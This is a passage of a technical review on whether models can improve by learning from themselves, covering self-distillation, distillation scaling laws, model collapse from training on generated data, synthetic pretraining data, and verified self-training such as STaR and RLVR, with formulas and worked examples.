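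Mobahi and colleagues then ran chains of more than ten rounds with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each chain ten times. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while test accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. They believe they were the first to observe the decline, which they could do because their chains were longer than those in earlier studies.

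### Keeping the original labels

The decline is avoidable if every student also trains on the original labels. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, study linear regression with a separate imitation weight ξ for each round. Setting one weight to zero lets a chain of k rounds reproduce a chain of k − 1, so an extra round never hurts if the weights are the best ones.

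Repeated distillation can also help a lot. In the example above, the best c for a single fit lowers the squared error only to 4.59, while the best c for two fits lowers it to 3.85, because two fits separate strong components from weak ones more sharply than any single fit can. If the weights can be chosen freely, the separation becomes exact. When the data have r independent directions of different strengths, r rounds reach the lowest error that any number of rounds can achieve. In favourable cases, this error is smaller than that of one round by a factor proportional to r.

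Those cases are special because the true signal must lie almost entirely along one direction. If all directions are equally strong, or the signal is spread equally over them, repeated distillation does no better than well-tuned ridge regression. On real data, one round of distillation cut an air-quality model's error from 2.01 to 1.99, and two rounds cut it to 1.06. On a dataset of household energy use, distillation gave no improvement.

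The best weights for the air-quality model were −0.9 and −16.2. A negative weight moves the student's targets past the labels, away from the teacher's predictions, which restores signal that the teacher had shrunk. Pareek and colleagues chose these weights using separate validation data. The theorem therefore describes a procedure that uses outside data in every round and even then cannot improve further after round r.

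### What the teacher costs

For language models, the relevant comparison is between distillation and spending the same computing power on ordinary training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They measured loss, the model's average surprise at real text, and fitted a law of the form

L_S = L_T + M · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

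L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and the teacher, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the amount of text it trains on. M is a positive factor that depends on how the two models compare as learners. As the student and its training data grow, its loss approaches the teacher's. The formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that beat their teachers.

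A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. Past that point, the student can no longer imitate the teacher well and gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

With enough text or compute, ordinary training always catches up with distillation. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, the best student is always worse than a model of the same size trained directly. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and when the student's training budget is modest.

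The apparent conflict with the born-again results seems to come from the amount of training data. The born-again networks trained on a small, fixed set of images, where distillation could extract more from scarce data, while Busbridge and colleagues had plenty of fresh text. At that scale, distillation mostly moves ability from one model to another using less compute, and a longer chain of copies would require training more teachers.

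### A teacher with extra information

Most recent work uses on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next word fragment at each point in that answer. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations it creates, including those that follow its mistakes.

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with something extra in its prompt. Let x be the problem, c now the extra text, and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer written so far. At each position, training reduces the difference between

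p(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) and p(· | x, y₍<t₎)

The whole training signal comes from the extra text. If that text changes none of the model's predictions, the two distributions are identical and the model learns nothing.

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to each mathematics problem and froze the teacher's weights. On three competition tests, the average score of a model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 37.1 to 42.5 after 100 training steps. A model with four billion weights rose from 61.2 to a peak of 63.6, then fell to 61.4 by step 100. A more powerful language model had written the solutions in the teacher's prompt, so the training still relied on an outside teacher.

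*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used feedback on the model's own attempts at programming problems. The teacher receives error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the model has found one in another attempt. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, improved from 27.9% to 48.8% on recent contest problems. A standard reinforcement-learning method that uses only pass-or-fail results reached 41.2%.

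The experiment also separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of the loop. In some runs the teacher's weights followed the student's, so that a better student made a better teacher:

| Teacher's weights | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% |
| Slow average of the student's weights | 49.3% |
| Student's weights, held close to the starting model | 50.6% |
| Student's current weights | 36.1% |

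Almost all of the improvement came from giving a fixed model useful feedback. That produced a gain of about 21 points, and an improving teacher added between 0.5 and 1.8 more, with standard errors nearly as large as that difference. Training eventually broke down when nothing restrained the teacher. The kind of feedback mattered more than whether the teacher improved. In a shorter comparison, students reached 39.9% with test output alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

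Researchers disagree about whether the extra input passes on knowledge or only prompts the model to use abilities it already has. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) takes the second view and calls such teachers "thinking switches". *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and argues that the solution need not be verified. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the teacher ran in a mode that reasons step by step and the student in a mode that answers directly. The worked solution was therefore not the only difference between them, which fits the switch view. If that view is right, much of the gain is amplification in this report's narrow sense, and repeating the process would soon exhaust that gain.

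Some versions replace the outside information with the model's own output. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists majority-vote answers as one option, but the vote can be wrong, as in R-Zero. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) builds the extra text from an agent's past experience and refreshes it during training. The teacher's advantage can then grow as the agent improves, but the experience still comes from an environment that responds to the agent's actions.

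### Strengthen, then copy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a loop called iterated distillation and amplification, which adds a costly strengthening step before each copy. ("Amplification" here means making a system stronger, not merely more consistent.) A turn has two steps:

1. Amplify. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to many copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The group is slow but more capable than one copy.
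2. Distil. A new model trains to give the group's answers directly. It then takes the old model's place in the next turn.

To check the safety of a long program, for example, the person might ask one copy of the model to list the functions that handle passwords and other copies to examine each function. The next model learns to assess the whole program in one step, so in the next round the person can ask about a system made of many such programs.

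Let a be the model's ability, m the factor by which the first step multiplies it, and r the share that survives copying. After one turn,

a_new = r · m · a

If strengthening multiplies the model's ability by m = 1.5 and the copy keeps a fraction r = 0.8 of it, ability grows by 20% a turn and is about six times as high after ten turns. If m falls to 1.25 as the model improves, growth stops. More accurate copying raises r toward 1 but cannot produce growth by itself, so any compounding has to come from m. The loop compounds only if m does not fall as the model improves.

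This depends on how the model is strengthened. AlphaZero also follows this pattern, with search as the strengthening step, and its proportional gains shrank. Another method is to average the predictions of several models. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models, whose averaged predictions were 61.1% accurate, compared with 58.9% for one model. A single student kept most of that gain, at 60.8%. But averaging works because the models make different mistakes. Ten students of the same teacher would probably make more similar mistakes, so a second round should gain less.

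Splitting questions has more potential, because a better model can handle larger parts. But some problems may not divide into easier ones, and errors add up. If an answer depends on 20 parts and each is right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. Distillation then copies the remaining errors into the next model.

### Weak teachers and cheap students

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. If the student reliably passed its teacher, it could supervise a still stronger model, and so on. Furlanello and colleagues provide a small test. They trained a DenseNet with 16.1 million weights, which reaches 17.69% error on CIFAR-100 when it learns from the true labels, on the outputs of four less accurate networks:

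| Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 30.05% | 24.93% |
| 25.32% | 18.49% |
| 20.88% | 17.52% |
| 19.08% | 16.79% |

Every student beat its teacher. But students trained by the two weakest teachers did worse than they would have with the true labels, and the student of the weakest teacher closed only 41% of the gap between that teacher and ordinary training. The students' advantage came from their better design, which people supplied. Repeating the process would require a more capable untrained or partly trained model at each step, so outside inputs would have to keep growing.

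Distillation can also help indirectly, by making models cheaper to run. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 8% of attempts, and a student that costs a tenth as much to run solves it in 5%. Ten attempts by the student cost the same as one by the teacher, and at least one of the ten succeeds 40% of the time. With a verifier to pick out the success, the student is the better choice. Busbridge and colleagues expect lower running costs to make this kind of search more practical.

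Self-distillation can save compute without shrinking the model. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments on science questions and tool use, self-distilled models gave answers that were on average less than a third as long as those from the standard method, and usually more accurate. The researchers also applied their method to individual programming problems, each so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving it in 64 attempts. By learning from error messages after each failure, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed with plain repetition.

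These savings could go toward a strengthening step, since the same budget would then allow more search before the next distillation. But a single tenfold saving raises the loop's output only once. For the gains to compound, each round would have to produce a similar proportional saving, or the extra search would have to become more productive.

### The four questions

A teacher model's outputs become the student's training targets, usually as probabilities for every class or token. The improvement is stored in the student's weights, and a smaller student also takes less compute to run.

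Plain self-distillation still uses the original training inputs, and its first teacher needs labels. Most versions that gain more also use true labels in every round, worked solutions, test results, a person who divides up questions, or a larger student.

When a model only copies itself, the gain per round shrinks quickly and usually becomes negative after a few rounds. In linear regression, keeping the labels and tuning the weights can prevent this decline, but progress still stops after a fixed number of rounds. Adding a strengthening step could in principle sustain growth, though none of the experiments here shows a constant proportional gain.

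A better student makes a better teacher, but in the one experiment that measured this effect, it accounted for only a small part of the improvement. The effect may be stronger in larger models. Hübotter and colleagues found that their method's advantage over standard reinforcement learning grew with model size. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, their method did worse than the standard one, apparently because small models are poor at learning from feedback in the prompt. The loop therefore depends on the model's ability to use extra information, which training on programming problems does not necessarily improve.

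## Training on a model's own unfiltered output

Distillation passes on the teacher's whole set of probabilities. In a simpler loop, one model generates text or images and the next trains on them without any filtering. Each model learns from only a finite sample of what the last one could have produced, so later generations lose whatever the sample leaves out. Repeating this loop can cause model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

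### Why the spread shrinks

The simplest generative model is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which is defined by only its mean and variance (a measure of spread). A training loop with this model starts by fitting a curve to n real measurements. Each later round draws n new numbers from the previous curve and fits another curve to them.

The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean comes from the same points, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the estimate comes out slightly too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the average shortfall for one fit as a factor of (n − 1)/n. Since every generation starts from the last one's curve, the expected variance after k generations is

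E[σ_k²] = (1 − 1/n)^k · σ²

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from that of the model that generated it, and nothing corrects these errors. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

The 37% is an average, raised by a few runs that keep much more of their variance. In half of all runs, less than about 13% remains. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in each run still tends to zero. The errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

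Rare events disappear first. Suppose the model is only a table of word frequencies, and each generation recounts the words in a text of fixed length drawn from the last table. A word whose count reaches zero can never return. For words that make up a small part of a long text, a formula from Suresh and colleagues gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
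|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. The bell curve's time to collapse is also roughly proportional to n. Modern training sets contain billions of examples, so sampling error alone would take far too many generations to matter for anything but the rarest content.

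*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of error besides sampling that can affect neural networks. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate humps, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. More data does not remove either error, so they can do damage within a few generations.

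### What the data-processing inequality forbids

A theorem from information theory limits what any such loop can gain. Let W stand for the unknown facts that the data should reveal, D₀ for the real data, and D₁, D₂ and so on for the datasets that successive models generate. If each dataset depends only on the one before it, they form a chain:

W → D₀ → D₁ → D₂ → …

The mutual information I(W; D) measures how much a dataset D reduces uncertainty about W. The data-processing inequality states that it can't rise along the chain:

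I(W; D_{k+1}) ≤ I(W; D_k)

Sampling, retraining and rewording cannot add information about the world that the original data lacked. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares this to bootstrapping, in which statisticians resample a dataset to see how uncertain an estimate is, without adding any new facts to the data.

The theorem allows the amount of information about W to stay the same, so it doesn't predict collapse. It also doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero needed no other information, but it needed an enormous amount of computation to play well. A language model might likewise learn more from its original data than it did in its first training run. And the theorem covers only a chain with no outside input. A new document, a second teacher, a verifier or a person's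 prompt can bring in information about W.

Language models face a further obstacle. Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each example. If a model with weights θ produces output y with probability p_θ(y), the average push from its own samples is

Σ_y p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Training a model on exact samples of its own output doesn't change it on average, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and the updates from individual samples cancel out. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) confirms this in practice. With a single pass over exact samples, the variety of a model's outputs stayed flat for five rounds. Other forms of self-training raised the model's confidence each round. They changed its overall confidence far more than its knowledge, and rescaling the outputs reversed most of the change. Any lasting change therefore comes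 from noise, repeated passes or a distorted sample.

### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original.

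Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues found that the ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also made more and more errors that the first model would never have made.

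The experiment is harsher than the theory because its models generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations it can find instead of drawing them at random. Beam search discards unusual text even if the model has learned the data perfectly, so the pushes no longer cancel out.

In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops for image generators: training only on synthetic data, adding synthetic data to a fixed real dataset, and adding it to new real data in every round. They reported that when new real data kept arriving, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the final model, but performance declined once the amount passed a threshold.

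### Replacing data and keeping it

Most of the early experiments discarded all or most of the old data in each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if every dataset stays in the training set. They analysed linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features. In each round, the latest model labels T examples, random noise with variance σ² is added to the labels, and a new model trains on the result.

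If new data replace the old, the expected squared error after n rounds is

E_replace = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

an earlier result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. If all data accumulate, starting with the real data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that

E_accumulate = σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) · π²/6

Each round adds its noise at full strength if its data replaces the previous round's, but if the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, which reduces its noise by a factor of i and its squared effect by a factor of i².

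A larger dataset is only part of the explanation. If each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been, the error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This is slower than before but still has no limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of its value after the first round:

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
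|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) finds a similar divide for bell curves. If each generation discards the old data, the variance persists only when the sample size grows faster than linearly. When data accumulate, linear growth is enough. By Turgeman and Tirer's bound for the accumulating case, a process that starts with 100 real points and adds only synthetic data keeps its expected variance at or above 98% of the true value. If each generation replaces the data instead, the expected variance falls to 37% of the true value after 100 generations.

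Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Test loss rose when they replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. The accumulating models also received more training, because their datasets kept growing, which might explain some of the falls. (TinyStories is itself the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic.)

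Models that generate the shapes of molecules followed the same pattern. For models that generate images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details like glasses disappeared.

### Why researchers still disagree

The debate continued after the accumulation result. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can do harm. Rylan Schaeffer, a joint first author of the accumulation paper, and others reply that the alarming cases assume unrealistic practices. Developers can keep old web data when they collect new data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that training sets have tended to grow over time, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

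Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit. The strong version means that a model stops benefiting from more data, which can happen even if its error never rises. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. With N examples, the squared error of the overall average is about

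σ²/N + (0.01σ)²

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The two terms are equal at N = 10,000, and adding more of the same mixture after that helps very little. The contamination is harmful here because the bad source never improves and nobody separates it out.

Turgeman and Tirer assume instead that the synthetic source improves along with the model. In each round, a batch of real and synthetic data joins the pool, with no labels to tell them apart, and a new bell curve replaces the old one. If r_t is the real share of batch t and b_t is the batch's share of the whole pool, the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

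r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + r₃b₃ + … = ∞

With batches of constant size, b_t shrinks like 1/t, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even 1%. The share can even fall toward zero like 1/log t, but 1/√t is too fast.

Convergence may still be too slow to be useful. The estimate of the mean converges at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is synthetic. Above that, its squared error falls roughly as t^(−2r), where t is the number of rounds and r is the real share of each batch. If 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for purely real data.

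He and colleagues consider the case where developers can't keep old real data, for instance because of privacy law, but can tell new real data from synthetic. With equal amounts of each, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When the task is to estimate a mean, this weighting cuts the squared error by 38% compared with using only the newest real batch. The synthetic data help because they preserve some information from earlier real batches, though keeping those batches would work better.

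Model collapse depends mainly on whether the original data remain available, whether new real data keep arriving, and whether the errors in the synthetic data shrink over time. The first two conditions usually hold for today's web-trained models, so rapid, total collapse is unlikely, though synthetic text may still slow progress or displace rare knowledge.

### Avoiding collapse is not improvement

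In the accumulation formula, every later model is worse than the first, which trained only on real data. A loop with bounded error can therefore be safe without ever making progress.

The clearest test on larger language models is *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026). It used the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open family of models whose training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them. The table shows the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning for models trained on text generated without a prompt.

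| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The larger model's perplexity improved in the first round, but the gain was gone by the second. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus didn't help either. Across all versions, the models lost between 0.9 and 2.2 points in three rounds, a slow decline rather than a collapse into nonsense.

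The training procedure wasn't the main problem, since training on a billion tokens of real text raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3. Nakamura and colleagues also tried keeping only a third of the generated text, selected by how predictable it was to the model. The best of these filters only matched the starting score of 59.9. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the text and later performance. Text quality looks like a better explanation, since GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the generated text in 77% to 98% of paired comparisons.

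Yang and colleagues think this suggests that successful self-training often depends on careful engineering. Nakamura and colleagues go further and attribute other groups' successes to prompts and filters that "inject external intelligence". This is plausible, but they didn't test such pipelines, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

Smaller models have done worse. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), after five generations of training on generated text, Pythia-160M had 2.13 times the perplexity of a copy trained on real text for just as long. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 1.46. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that four programming models' scores on a hard coding test fell to nearly zero after five rounds, even with simple filters.

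### Rephrasing and synthetic pretraining data

Synthetic text is nevertheless common in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and it often works well. The usual method starts from real documents. Yang and colleagues describe WRAP, a 2024 method in which a language model rewrites web pages in styles such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. Training on both the original and rewritten pages made learning about three times as fast. But the rewriting model was larger than the models trained on its output, so some of the benefit may have come from distillation.

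Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, removed this complication by using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as writer and student. Training on a set of texts raised accuracy on questions about them by at most 3.5%, while training on the model's own rephrasings of those texts raised it by 16.6%. The data-processing inequality allows this because the facts were already in the texts. Rephrasing them in many ways made them easier for the model to learn.

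The method was much less effective on anatomy questions. Training on rephrased textbooks raised accuracy by 3.0%, while letting the model look up passages during the test raised it by 12.6%. So the textbooks contained useful information that the model didn't learn from the rephrased versions.

Compounding depends on whether a better model writes better training data, which Kotha and colleagues measured directly. For an 8-billion-weight student, replacing a 3-billion-weight writer with an 8-billion-weight one added 3.8% to accuracy, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2%. Training the writer on the texts first made no clear difference. A second turn of the loop would therefore gain almost nothing from starting with a better writer. Within a single turn, each doubling of the number of rephrasings raised accuracy by about the same amount, so equal gains required ever more text.

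Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining gets more from the original corpus by training a model on how documents relate to one another, then having it write new documents based on existing ones. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that presents the method, stresses that it needs no stronger teacher model. Yang and colleagues report that it achieved about 60% of the gain that 20 times as much unique real text would have brought. This is the strongest case of a model improving its own pretraining, but the gain comes from relationships that ordinary pretraining had left unused, so repeating the process would require finding more unused structure.

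Mixing synthetic data with natural text also matters. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which combining about 30% rephrased text with natural web text sped up learning five- to tenfold. Training on textbook-style synthetic data alone showed signs of collapse when the dataset was small.

### What a teacher or a prompt adds

A different teacher can supply knowledge that the student's own data lacked. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Yang and colleagues describe as trained almost entirely on text from GPT-4, matched or beat GPT-4 on some reasoning tests. The teacher can also act as a judge. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a fully trained model to rewrite pretraining text and judge the results. A stronger judge mainly improved the student's writing. Replacing a fine-tuned Llama 3 judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised the student's writing quality score from 72.1 to 84.3, but raised its average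 on standard tests only from 49.6 to 51.1.

A prompt brings in far less information, but it can still create a training signal. Training a model on faithful samples of its own output doesn't change its weights on average. But when a person asks for a clear Python tutorial for beginners, the model writes from a different distribution than it would without the request. Training on the tutorials without the prompt then shifts the model's ordinary output toward them. The person has chosen which of the model's existing abilities should become more common. The designers of the first Phi model did this by specifying the structure, audience and topics of its lessons.

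A model's unfiltered output can be useful as context even when training directly on it is harmful. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses self-distillation, giving the teacher one of the model's own earlier answers, with its reasoning, as a hint. This raised scores by 5.2 points without any filtering. When 75% of the answers were wrong, it still raised scores by 3.3 points, while ordinary training on the same answers lowered them by 4.4 points. The full method, which filters the answers, gained 10.2 points, but only 3.1 when the teacher received no hint.

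### The four questions

This loop trains a model on samples of its own text, images or other data. Any gain or damage stays in the weights, and if each generation's samples are added to the earlier data, their mistakes also stay in the training set.

The loop needs its original real data to avoid collapse, and it also needs new real data to approach the true distribution. It has needed something more to improve a language model, such as source documents to rephrase, a prompt, a stronger teacher or a training method that uses the original data more fully.

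Plain copying has no expected gain in any round of training, and in practice it usually makes the model slightly worse each time. Rephrasing can bring a large gain in the first round, but later rounds should gain much less, because using a better model for the rephrasing added little in the one direct test.

Making the model better adds little to the next round of training. A better generator reproduces its training data more faithfully, which helps to prevent collapse, but a model can learn nothing new from a perfect copy of that data. Rephrasing could in principle benefit from a more capable model, but Kotha and colleagues found that even a model with 70 billion weights produced only slightly more useful training text than one with 8 billion.

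## Training on a model's own verified output

A language model gains nothing on average from training on unfiltered samples of its own text, but it can improve if each answer is checked first. In the loops covered here, people supply the problems, the model attempts them, and a verifier selects the attempts the model learns to repeat.

### From STaR to reinforcement learning

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with a large set of questions and their final answers, but no worked solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes one round in four steps:

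1. Generate. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. Filter. The system keeps only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. Rationalise. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. Train. The model trains on both sets of reasoning.

Without the third step, this is rejection sampling, which means making many attempts, discarding the failures and training on the rest. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), STaR improved a model about as much as fine-tuning one 30 times larger. A later variant, V-STaR, also used the failed attempts to train a second model that judges solutions. It raised accuracy by 4% to 17% on common coding and mathematics tests.

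STaR only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Questions that are easy to guess also let bad reasoning through the filter. Suppose a model can work out 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so two-thirds of the reasoning that passes the filter will come from guesses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call RLVR the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less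 likely.

A common version called GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward, its score is

(r − group average) / group standard deviation

With two successes in eight attempts, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving a problem, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

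### What the verdict adds

The previous section showed that a model's own samples push its weights in no particular direction, because the individual updates cancel out. Multiplying each update by the reward r(y) changes the sum:

Σ_y r(y) p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y r(y) p_θ(y) = ∇ P(correct)

The average update now points toward a higher success rate. The model wrote every answer, but the answers were checked against reference answers or tests that it had no access to. Each round therefore brings in outside information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit this loop.

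The amount of information a model gains from its own verified output depends on how often it succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, keeping only the correct answers shifts its distribution by log₂(1/p) bits. The shift is 6 bits for a problem it solves once in 64 attempts, 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, and 0.15 bits at 90%. But rare successes take many attempts to find, so the average per attempt is p · log₂(1/p), which peaks at about half a bit when the model succeeds 37% of the time. The model therefore learns very little per attempt from problems that are far too hard or already easy.

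A fixed set of problems therefore gets less useful as the model improves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 68.69% to 77.06%, but its accuracy on new problems stayed around 72%.

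More detailed feedback can help with hard problems. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 earns a reward for the final answer. If each step is rewarded, half the attempts earn a reward for the first one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. It did not learn the behaviour from pass-or-fail rewards, but more frequent rewards raised the rate to nearly 50%. Someone has to supply those extra rewards, so the result is evidence that better feedback helps, not that the loop can sustain itself.

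### Two theories of the limit

The first theory is sharpening, in which training moves probability toward answers that the model already rates highly. Many training methods reward correct answers while penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a general form for the ideal result:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1/τ) · e^(r(y)/λ)

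Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and τ controls how strongly training favours common answers regardless of reward. With τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/λ), so a success rate of zero stays at zero. If that factor is ten and every turn starts from the last turn's model, a success rate of 1% becomes 9%, then 50%, 91% and 99%. The odds grow exponentially, but the success rate stops rising once the model solves the problem reliably.

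When τ is below 1, the outcome also depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed. Ignoring the reward, τ = ½ squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time. If the other 80% is spread over 80 wrong answers at 1% each, the right answer rises to 83%. If one wrong answer has 50% and thirty others have 1% each, the right answer falls to 14% and that wrong answer rises to 85%.

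Two other studies support the sharpening view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights solutions the model already samples.

The second theory concerns the generation–verification gap, the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them. A model that judges its own work can improve only where it checks answers better than it produces them. Suppose 30% of its answers are right, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 27 right ones and 21 wrong ones pass, so a model that learns to reproduce them will be right 56% of the time. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy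 would stay at 30%.

A second round of training may add nothing. The remaining wrong answers are ones the model's own check accepts, so if its judgments don't change, all its new answers pass and the filter has no effect. Further progress then requires better checking. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that models without outside feedback often do worse after revising their own reasoning, which suggests that their checking is often poor.

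An exact outside verifier removes this second limit, because it accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The model still has to produce a right answer at least once before training can reinforce it.

### A worked crossover

The sharpening theory predicts that a trained model will do better with few attempts but may do worse with many. Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. The table shows the share of problems each model solves at least once in k attempts.

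| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 18 attempts. Training has made the model better at 60 problems, but it can no longer solve 40 others. With only one attempt, the trained model is still far better, since the base model needs 16 attempts to match it.

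### Yue and colleagues against ProRL

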